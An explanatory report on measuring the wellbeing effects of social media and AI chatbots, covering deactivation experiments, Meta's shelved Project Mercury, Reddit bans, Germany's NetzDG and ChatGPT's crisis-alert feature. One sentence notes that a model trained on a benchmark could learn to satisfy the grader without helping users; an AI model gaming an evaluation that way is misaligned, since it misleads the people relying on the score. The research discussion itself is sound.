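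Reliability is a moderate problem. When the grading model judged the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. Human experts also disagreed with each other. On four metrics that several experts reviewed, pairs of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports similar disagreement in safety ratings of mental health conversations, with a correlation of 0.49 between an automatic grader and a person and only 0.41 between two people. Even if a grader matches people as well as they match each other, it may be measuring something rather vague.

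The ranking of models also depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of the ten models at avoiding harmful behaviour if every conversation counts equally, but fourth if each of the benchmark's component tests counts equally. On one component, about intruding on users' plans, every model showed the harmful behaviour every time, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly suspect a fault in the test.

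More fundamentally, nobody has yet shown that improving the score improves users' lives. ImpactBench acknowledges that the score is a surrogate for that outcome.

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the researchers found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and a filter removed those before anyone read them. The advice was almost perfect by the standards of a safety test, but it did no more for people's wellbeing than a chat about hobbies. A test that nearly every message passes can't distinguish helpful advice from advice that is merely harmless.

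In the loneliness trial, the chatbot expressed more empathy in its messages than the human partners did, but the students who became less lonely were the ones texting a person. A grader looking for empathy would have preferred the chatbot. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a score based only on the chatbot's messages would not capture the support students gave.

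Kirk and colleagues' trial gives more support to several of ImpactBench's metrics, which penalise a chatbot for claiming to have feelings or presenting itself as a special friend. That kind of behaviour did increase people's attachment in the trial, but attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest. A score that counted each extra sign of affection as a further risk would have ranked the versions wrongly by attachment. It also would not have predicted emotional health, which was the same with warm and cold versions.

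Researchers could test the scores properly by randomising people to models that score differently, then checking whether users of the higher-scoring models were doing better. With 20,000 people divided among ten models for several months, chance would shift the average wellbeing of each model's users by about 0.02 SD, so a gap of 0.1 SD between the best and worst models would be clear. With only ten models, however, the correlation between score and wellbeing would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Researchers would also need to repeat the trial if companies began training their models to pass the benchmark, because a model could learn to satisfy the grader without helping users any more.

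## Experiments that take the product away

In most of the longer chatbot trials, everyone had a chatbot, so researchers could compare one version with another but couldn't compare using a chatbot with not using one. To make that second comparison, researchers can run a *withdrawal experiment*, in which they recruit people who already use a product, pay a random selection of them to stop, and see how they fare against those who carry on.

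Among affordable designs, experiments that take the product away come closest to the medical practice of counting deaths from every cause. A woman who gives up Facebook loses the arguments, advertisements and birthday reminders, and gets back the time she spent on them. The effect also includes whatever she does with that time, such as sleeping more, calling a friend or opening TikTok. Researchers don't have to list all the ways the product affects her beforehand or work out which of them matter.

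This design still detects effects only on the outcomes researchers choose to measure. A trial that measures only mood will capture every way the product affects mood but miss its effects on people's work or sleep.

### Who and what the design leaves out

The results apply only to people who will stop for the money on offer. Those who refuse may be the most dependent on the product, or may benefit the most from it, like a disabled man who needs a chatbot to write his letters. Suppose that 30% of users would accept the payment and gain 0.1 SD in wellbeing from quitting, while the other 70% would refuse it and would lose 0.05 SD if they had to quit. The experiment would show a gain of 0.1 SD from quitting, but the average effect if all users quit would be 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.05 = −0.005 SD.

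Stopping also doesn't exactly reverse the effects of starting. If someone's friendships faded over two years of heavy use, a two-week break probably won't restore them, so a short experiment could miss most of the harm. People may be restless for the first few days without a habit, which would make the product look better for them than it is.

Researchers rarely survey anyone except the participants. If a man stops asking a chatbot for recipes and calls his sister for them instead, she may enjoy the calls or find them a nuisance, but the results won't include her reaction.

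An experiment on scattered individuals also can't show what would happen if everyone stopped. One teenager who leaves Instagram misses the plans her friends make there, but if the whole class leaves, they will make their plans somewhere else. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s is closer to the whole class leaving. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) describes 15-year-olds losing Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok together. But the ban has no randomised control group, so its effects will be hard to separate from other changes in teenagers' lives.

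### Facebook before two elections

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The control group were users who would also have deactivated for that amount but kept their accounts.

Two of the researchers then led a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the collaboration with Meta that also tested chronological feeds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran it like this:

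1. Meta placed invitations in users' feeds. People who clicked said whether they would deactivate their account for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150.
2. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to stop and normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.
3. Chance assigned 27% of them to stop for six weeks and the rest to stop for one.
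4. After the election, the researchers surveyed both groups and matched them to public records of voting and campaign donations. Some participants also let them track which apps they used.

The study therefore compares people who spent five more weeks off the platform with people who had gone back to it. Everyone could still use Messenger and WhatsApp.

| Outcome of quitting Facebook | 2018 experiment | 2020 experiment |
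|---|---|---|
| Time use | More television alone and more time with family and friends | 37 minutes a day less on the Facebook app, but only 9 less on all phone apps |
| News knowledge | Down 0.19 SD | No clear change in the overall index, though people knew less general news |
| Political polarisation | Down 0.16 SD | Close to zero |
| Wellbeing or mood | Up 0.09 SD | Up 0.06 SD |

In 2018, people who quit became a little happier and less polarised, but they knew less about the news. Someone who measured only wellbeing would have recommended quitting without mentioning the loss of news knowledge. In the 2020 experiment, quitting either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on whether people voted.

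On polarisation, the 2020 result deserves more weight because its Facebook sample was over ten times larger than in any earlier experiment of this kind. But both results may be right. A presidential campaign reaches people through so many channels that leaving one could affect polarisation less than it does before a midterm.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the mood results for 2020. The researchers asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, and combined the answers into one index. The index improved by 0.060 SD without Facebook and by 0.041 SD without Instagram. An earlier version (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) gives p < 0.001 for Facebook and p = 0.016 for Instagram. After correction for all 61 outcomes in the researchers' plan, only the Facebook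 result remained significant.

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is just over a fifth of the average benefit of psychological programmes such as mindfulness courses.

Not everyone stayed away. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the people paid to stop used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers allowed for this with what amounts to a division:

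**effect of quitting = effect of the offer ÷ share of use that the offer removed**

The offer removed about 87% of Facebook use. An improvement of roughly 0.052 SD across everyone who received it therefore becomes 0.052 ÷ 0.87, or 0.060 SD, for those it persuaded to stop. This assumes that the offer affected mood only by getting people to quit, and not, for example, through the extra $125 itself.

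The app records also show that people who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who quit Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram result is therefore the effect of replacing Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and a web browser. People who spent that time off their phones might fare quite differently.

Young women may have gained much more than average from quitting Instagram. Women aged 18 to 24 who quit improved by 0.111 SD, while no other group's improvement was clearly different from zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the four age and sex groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). The result is weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason to run a trial on young women.

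Fewer than one in 500 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample, mostly because few people click on such invitations. Weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users corrects for differences in politics or education, but not for whatever makes someone curious about quitting. The randomised estimate is still much better evidence than a correlation. When Allcott and colleagues analysed the same data with standard non-experimental methods, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions.

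### Project Mercury

Meta had also started its own withdrawal experiment. The public learned about it in November 2025 from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing by school districts suing the company.

According to the internal documents that the plaintiffs quote, Meta designed the study in late 2019 under the name Project Mercury. It planned to ask a random selection of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. The survey company Nielsen would help it measure polarisation, news consumption, wellbeing and daily social contact, using surveys and records from the apps and participants' phones. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and didn't publish the results.

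The plaintiffs argue that Meta buried evidence of harm. They quote an employee who worried that, if the results leaked, the company would look like tobacco firms that had known cigarettes were bad and kept quiet. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta said internally that it stopped the study because the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether this bias could really explain the whole effect.

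Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, explained this reason more fully in posts that LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reproduces. He said that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome people's expectations, and that the study stopped because it could not. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

The public evidence doesn't establish why Meta stopped. The plaintiffs' account of the pilot gives no sample size, effect size or confidence interval, and Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) noted that the underlying documents were not public. Abandoning a study after a failed pilot can be proper, but Meta could have published the pilot along with its doubts so that other researchers could judge whether those doubts were reasonable.

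The pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect on depression. The plaintiffs date the pilot's results to September 2020, the month Meta began deactivating accounts for the election experiment. That experiment was much larger and longer, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication. People who quit Facebook for the experiment reported 0.039 SD less depression and perhaps slightly less anxiety. The experiment didn't measure loneliness.

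A company can also influence the result by choosing the questions. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) discusses newly released documents about another Meta study, on young people's mental health. In the documents, researchers ask whether the company's lawyers would approve the study if it asked only about social support and positive outcomes. A withdrawal experiment with that questionnaire could miss even a large rise in anxiety. It seems wise to give outside academics control over which outcomes are measured, as well as the right to publish.

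### What people expect from quitting

Stone's objection is serious for every withdrawal experiment. The patients in CAST couldn't tell whether they were taking a placebo, but people always know whether they have quit Facebook. As in trials with a waiting list, hope alone may lift their mood for a while, or they may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a *demand effect*.

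As its main safeguard, the 2020 experiment had the control group stop too, but for one week instead of six. Everybody had therefore joined a study about quitting, so any boost from joining was the same in both groups. But people may expect more from six weeks off than from one. Suppose expectations raise mood scores by 0.05 SD in the six-week group and 0.03 SD in the one-week group. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit by 0.02 SD, which is a smaller error than 0.05 SD but still a third of the reported Facebook effect.

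Voting records and app logs are less exposed to the problem because they don't depend on what participants believe. In the 2018 experiment, people reported moving much of their freed time offline, but phone tracking in 2020 showed that most of the freed time went to other apps. Researchers can also make their interest less obvious. Allcott and colleagues did this, perhaps by accident, when they put three questions about mood into a long survey about politics.

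For a more direct test, the researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they expect quitting to help, and tell the other half that they expect it to hurt. If both halves gave similar answers, demand effects would probably be small. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such effects are limited in studies like theirs, but they don't claim to have excluded them.

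Stone went further and said that results like the pilot's are no evidence of the actual effect of using the platform. That doesn't follow, because if a woman believes Facebook is bad for her and feels guilty every evening she spends on it, the guilt is an effect of using it, and an all-cause measure ought to include it. The objection does show that the benefit of quitting might disappear if public opinion about Facebook improved.

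### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to AI. The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users for people who spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and would give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The experiment ran from May to July 2026 with 625 people, who were randomly assigned to go without AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people).

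A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device during the ban, though it couldn't detect someone using a different assistant on a phone. Participants answered five surveys during the experiment, short questionnaires on most other days, and a follow-up survey two weeks later.

Few participants treated ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Trials that supply companion chatbots can't show whether this kind of practical use affects people's social lives.

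The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The intervals come from the published estimates and p-values.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | +0.02 to +0.19 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | +0.03 to +0.34 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.00 to +0.28 | 0.053 |
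| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | +0.04 to +0.26 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.27 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | −0.20 to +0.11 | 0.576 |

Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or general wellbeing. They write in their summary that deactivation significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average increase was not significant. The increase did grow significantly over the two weeks.

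Participants' accounts suggest how a work tool could make people lonelier. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no change in social life. People who socialised more after one week also tended to be less lonely after two. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't randomise socialising, so a good week could have caused both.

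Time spent working is a poor measure of what people lost by giving up AI. Someone who works the same eight hours without an assistant may get less done or do worse work. Since most participants used ChatGPT mainly to be productive, the experiment measured its social harms much more thoroughly than its main benefit. The interval for hours worked is also wide enough to include a modest change in either direction.

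### How far to trust the loneliness result

The p-value of 0.028 for loneliness is not strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues had preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, so they did not correct either for multiple testing. That is defensible, but a Bonferroni correction for just those two outcomes would lower the threshold to 0.025, which the loneliness result would narrowly miss. The findings on social support and in-person contact remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

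The effect may also be smaller than 0.10 SD. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but repeated surveys made the experiment more sensitive. The width of the interval implies it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, such an experiment would find a significant result only about one time in five, and only when chance had inflated the estimate.

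Uneven drop-out is a bigger worry. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, since people could earn an $80 bonus for two weeks of abstinence but only $5.71 for one day. About 14% of the 14-day group's finishers were therefore people of a kind who dropped out of the one-day group. On the unfavourable assumption that their loneliness would have fallen by 0.5 SD more than everyone else's even without the ban, they would have added 0.14 × 0.5, or 0.07 SD, to the ban's apparent benefit. The researchers got similar estimates when they adjusted for who had left, but the adjustment works only if the recorded characteristics explain why people left.

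Expectations may also have affected the results, since everyone knew how long they had gone without AI, and loneliness, support and social contact were all self-reported. A person who has agreed to live without AI for a fortnight might also make a special effort to see friends. But people hoping to feel better would probably have reported better moods too, and the experiment detected no such improvement. There is also less obvious reason to expect giving up a work tool to reduce loneliness than to expect leaving Facebook to improve mood. Expectations may therefore have contributed, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern on their own.

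Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.30), larger than during the ban. People had gone back to AI by then, so the gap should have shrunk unless they had formed new habits. The 14-day group did report using AI much less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages or time. The records cover only one assistant and about half the participants, so the self-reports could still be accurate. Alternatively, people who had completed the longer ban may have given the answers they thought it should have produced.

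Only 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group answered that follow-up, so the lasting effect is less certain than the effect during the ban. OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not favor its product.

Loneliness fell more during the ban among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. If each hour spent with AI reduces human contact, the heaviest daily users should have seen the largest fall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant becomes part of people's routines over time. That is possible, but long-standing users may differ from recent ones in other ways.

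A replication could fix several of these problems cheaply. Researchers could pay both groups the same large bonus for finishing the surveys, which would reduce the uneven drop-out, and ask participants beforehand what they expect from quitting. With permission, they could also count participants' calls and messages to other people from phone records, and ask employers or teachers about the quality of participants' work.

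## Studies of content moderation and crisis flagging

Most studies of content moderation are observational. Researchers can pay randomly chosen people to quit Facebook, but they can't randomise which extremist forums Reddit bans. Instead, they study removals that a platform made for its own reasons, comparing the months before and after, or places that the change affected more and less. This gives weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but researchers can still follow people to other websites, and a few studies count crimes offline.

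### What a removal count leaves out

Platforms usually judge moderation by how much rule-breaking content they remove or by the share of all views that goes to such content. The amount removed can rise even as more of this content stays online. For example, if a platform removes 6,000 of the 10,000 hateful posts published in January and 9,000 of the 20,000 published in February, removals rise by half, but the number of hateful posts left online rises from 4,000 to 11,000.

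The share of views is a better measure because it reflects what people see. It still falls if the people posting move to another site and their readers follow. Neither figure includes harmless posts that the platform removed by mistake. Counting successful appeals would miss mistakes that no one appealed, so a company would do better to have outside reviewers check a random sample of removals.

Moderation can also improve what people see without changing how they behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The filter made offensive content less visible, but users behaved much as before. Sparing people some abuse may be reason enough to use a filter, but a company shouldn't assume that the filter will also improve users' behaviour.

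### Where banned communities went

On Reddit itself, bans seem to have worked. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites earlier research in which about 20% of affected accounts became inactive after Reddit banned several communities in 2015, and about 15% of affected users left for good after a larger round of bans in 2020. Other research on the 2015 bans found that the people who stayed used much less hate speech. However, researchers can't tell from an account's inactivity on Reddit whether its owner moved to another platform.

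Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities from Reddit to websites their members had set up. The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels was for men who believed they would be lonely because of their looks. They compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site. The_Donald's daily posts fell by 55% and its active users by 65%. Posts in the Incels community fell by 73%.

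The people who remained in The_Donald sounded angrier. Among posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 42%. The toxicity of the Incels' posts did not change significantly.

The fall in posts more than offsets the rise in toxicity. If members had kept mentioning those targets in the same share of posts, the number of toxic posts would have dropped to 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 of its earlier level, or by about a third. The targets actually made up a smaller share of what members wrote, so the true fall was probably larger. This is reassuring if the harm comes from the amount of abuse, but less so if it comes from a few members becoming more extreme, which an average over thousands of posts would be unlikely to show.

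Posts per user also rose on both new sites, because the casual members had dropped out. To check whether the bans had made people more active, the researchers found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both Reddit and The_Donald's new site. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted about 43% less after the move.

In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) studied Voat, a Reddit imitation that had very few rules and closed in 2020. Ahmed counted posts and comments in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after each Reddit ban, and estimated how many of them discussed moving from one site to the other.

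| Community that Reddit banned | Voat activity before | Voat activity after | Share about moving, before | Share about moving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate (2015) | 180 | 46,750 | 3.81% | 0.56% |
| GreatAwakening (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 | 0.11% | 0.43% |
| CringeAnarchy (2019) | 369 | 2,048 | 6.33% | 0.81% |

Activity jumped in all three forums, although in CringeAnarchy it had begun to rise just before the ban. In FatPeopleHate the number of messages about moving rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share fell by 85% because the forum as a whole grew even faster.

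Ahmed couldn't match users between the two sites, so the figures don't show how many people moved. They also don't show whether total activity rose or fell, since that depends on how much Reddit lost. Of the studies here, only the one by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured a community before and after its move, and even they could have missed members who went to a third site.

### What happened to everyone else

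Voat also had ordinary forums for jokes, video games and technology. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six of these through four waves of Reddit bans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forums' average toxicity rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 by mid-2018 and stayed there. Toxicity in Reddit's forum for jokes remained flat over the same years.

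Newcomers had this effect even though, in most months, fewer than 5% of them became as well connected as the top tenth of existing users. They mostly talked to each other, and there were so many of them that the older core mattered less and less.

It is plausible that Reddit's bans moved some of its toxicity to Voat users who only wanted to talk about video games, but the evidence is fairly weak. Tomašević and colleagues searched for the month when each forum's toxicity trend changed, and found dates scattered between 2015 and 2020 rather than clustered around the bans. Voat's lax rules could have attracted hostile people even without the bans. The six forums were also small, with 2,000 to 3,000 regular users in total after the initial influx, while Reddit's jokes forum alone averaged 250,000 a month.

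Bans may also have had a beneficial side effect. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people trying to leave anti-feminist movements, in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* They predicted the forum's activity from 48 other forums with a similar audience and compared the prediction with its actual activity. After Reddit banned two large anti-feminist communities, activity in the recovery forum was 88% and 65% above the prediction. The number of first-time posters who had previously belonged to the radical communities also rose, by 95% and 23%.

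Instead of banning a community, Reddit can *quarantine* it, which hides it from search results and puts a warning in front of it. Russo and colleagues found little evidence that this softer measure sent people to the recovery forum. Posting there is only a surrogate for leaving a movement, and some newcomers might have come to argue, although the researchers saw no spike in toxicity. A company that counted only removed posts would have had no reason to look at this forum, so it would have missed what may be one of the best effects of the bans.

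### Banned hashtags and banned accounts

People can also get round a restriction without leaving the platform. Around 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags that promoted eating disorders. Users responded by misspelling the tags, for example by changing #proana to #proanaa. *Thyghgapp*, by Chancellor and colleagues, analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

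The university's headline also says that banning words makes things worse, but this comparison can't establish that, because the people who invented new spellings may already have been the most unwell. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) suggests the opposite, since it found that weaker moderation on X was associated with echo chambers that amplified praise of anorexia. That comparison has a similar flaw, because people choose which platform to use. Neither result shows whether moderation changed how many people starved themselves.

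Evasion also makes later measurement harder. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who eventually stopped using tags or other identifying text in their posts. To anyone tracking the banned words, the problem would have seemed to disappear. The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations first. Instagram could have tested that by randomly assigning users to see either the links or an empty page, then asking both groups about their eating and whether they had sought help.

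Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the internet regulator's findings after three months. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, but more than 8 in 10 were still using social media, and most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before. Counting only closed accounts would greatly overstate the law's effect.

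The regulator, eSafety, also found that parents had become less aware of their children's social media use, particularly among girls and children aged 10 to 12. This off-target effect is worrying because a child hiding an account may be slower to tell a parent about a stranger's messages. The findings on displacement were somewhat more encouraging, as *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

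A separate study in The BMJ found little evidence of any immediate fall in use, according to BMJ Group. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the study was small, covered a single state, and measured use rather than mental health, school results or self-harm. The regulator's evaluation will run longer, with its last survey scheduled for the end of 2027, according to eSafety's *Early days early insights* (2026).

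### Germany's NetzDG law

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines whether Germany's NetzDG law reduced attacks on refugees. The law threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. It became law in October 2017, and penalties began in January 2018.

Attacks were already falling by then, so comparing the totals before and after would give the law too much credit. The researchers instead used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes over time in places that were more and less exposed. They measured exposure by how many people in each town followed the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party whose page had spread a lot of anti-refugee material. An invented example shows the calculation:

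| Attacks per 100 towns per quarter | Before the law | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with many AfD followers | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| Towns with few AfD followers | 20 | 15 | −5 |

**Estimated effect = −9 − (−5) = −4**

The method uses the fall of 5 in the less exposed towns to estimate the effect of everything else that changed in Germany. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the law both groups of towns would have changed by the same amount. This can easily be false. If attacks would have dropped by a quarter everywhere without the law, they would have fallen by 7.5 in the more exposed towns and 5 in the others, so 2.5 of the difference of 4 would have had nothing to do with the law.

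Nobody can test the assumption directly, because we can't observe Germany without the law. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the law, and they did. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also considered whether tensions were simply easing in right-wing areas after the 2017 election. If so, attacks should have fallen in towns with many AfD voters, but they rose relative to other towns. Some other event could still have affected AfD Facebook users and not AfD voters, but it is hard to think of one.

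The study reports that attacks fell by 1% for each additional SD of exposure, which may understate the reduction. It analysed a transformed count of attacks. Changes in that count approximate percentage changes only when the counts are large, and before the law at least 85% of the quarterly town records had no attacks. Relative to the average transformed count before the law, the fall is about 7.5%. Either way, the data suggest a real but modest reduction.

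Difference-in-differences also can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere, because the effect cancels out when places are compared. To estimate the national effect, the researchers compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate crimes had followed a similar path before the law. The comparison suggested about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds each year. The estimate is less convincing than the comparison between towns, since a change in how German police recorded hate crimes could produce the same difference.

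Counting attacks, unlike counting posts, accounts for displacement, because the number of attacks would not have fallen if people had planned the same ones on another app. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve. So the law probably made attacks harder to organise without changing many people's views. An evaluation that measured only attitudes would have missed the fall in attacks.

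The other results were mostly favourable. Among the most toxic quarter of Twitter users, the toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19%, though part of that drop came from Twitter deleting the worst tweets. The number of people using the regulated platforms rose by about 8% compared with other sites and countries, which suggests that the law didn't drive users away overall.

It could still have silenced some people unfairly. These figures would not count a refugee who lost a post that quoted an insult in order to condemn it. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would have to include harm to free speech, which is harder to measure. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort debate and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead.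 Such rewording would need its own evaluation, because targets might find a politely worded threat harder to recognise.

### Crisis alerts in ChatGPT

A system that screens users for suicide risk works much like one that screens for hate speech. Software scans messages, people review some of them, and the company can easily count what it has flagged. But a mistake about suicide risk could be much more serious, and nearly all of the system's effects happen outside the product.

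OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such system, which the company launched in May 2026. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who must accept the role. After that it works like this:

1. Software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
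3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers are concerned too, the contact gets a short message that mentions self-harm and asks them to check in. The message doesn't include the chat.

Alerting a trusted contact avoids some of the problems with sending police, since the user chooses the contact and can remove them at any time. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can already receive similar alerts, but teenagers have less say in who is alerted, and their parents may be the reason they are upset.

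The announcement includes endorsements from two experts but no results. It gives no figure for any of the six outcomes that belong in a portfolio for this feature, or even for the number of alerts. The best available substitutes are mostly from 988, the American crisis line:

| Outcome | Related evidence | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% below forecast after 988 began | It concerns a phone line, and other things changed too |
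| Suicide attempts | American emergency departments record 616,000 visits for self-harm | Nobody has linked this total to chatbot alerts |
| Contact with care | 988 counsellors answer about 90% of calls | It doesn't show how many chatbot users call |
| Police visits | About one 988 call in 120 led to an involuntary dispatch | A frightened friend may call the police more or less readily than a counsellor |
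| False alarms | OpenAI accepts that an alert may not reflect what someone is going through | It gives no rate |
| Willingness to disclose | In a 2023 poll, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement | People may feel differently about a friend they chose |

False alarms are likely to be common because serious danger is rare. In an invented example, a million users are enrolled and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given month. The software correctly flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. If reviewers then approve 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones, the contacts receive 810 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Human review helps a lot by removing most of the wrong flags, but even good reviewers may send more false alarms than real ones.

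False alerts are also hard to identify. If a friend responds to an alert and nothing happens, the user may never have been in danger, or the friend may have saved her life. Evaluators would need a clinician to judge the risk from what the user had written before the alert, without knowing what happened afterwards. They should also ask users how they felt about the alert. A mistaken alert does little harm if it leads to a pleasant phone call, but it could do a lot if it reveals a private conversation to a controlling partner.

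The chat logs can't measure willingness to disclose, because a user who hides distress to avoid an alert looks the same in them as one who feels better. OpenAI would need to survey current and former users outside ChatGPT and ask whether they had hidden suicidal thoughts from the chatbot or anyone else.

Low enrolment may be a bigger problem than any of this. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that over a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer opened a new account, the app never mentioned the feature, and it wasn't yet available in voice conversations. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, said people in her focus groups wanted an option like this. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, warned that seriously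 suicidal people often think they are a burden to others. They may therefore be the least likely to name anyone.

Comparing people who enrol with people who don't would be misleading for the same reason. Those who enrol have at least one person they trust, which probably makes them safer already. OpenAI could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which users see a prompt to set up a contact. It would then compare outcomes between everyone who saw the prompt and everyone who didn't, and divide the difference by the difference in enrolment rates, much as researchers did in the Facebook deactivation experiment.

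Such a trial would need about 740,000 people per group to detect the effect. This assumes that 5% of users who discuss suicide would otherwise go to hospital for self-harm within a year, that having a trusted contact cuts this risk by a tenth, and that the prompt persuades one user in five to enrol. OpenAI may have enough users, but it would need their permission to link their accounts to hospital records. A survey about disclosure would be more practical. With the same enrolment rate, it would need about 39,000 people per group to detect a change of 0.1 SD among those who enrolled because of the prompt.

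## Finding unexpected harms after release

Even a careful outcome portfolio will miss harms that nobody foresaw. For example, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of the companion chatbot Soulmate after it shut down. The users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion in other chatbots. Few evaluators would have listed grief over a discontinued product in advance. Drug regulators and online companies have several ways of looking for effects that nobody predicted.

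### Reports from users and doctors

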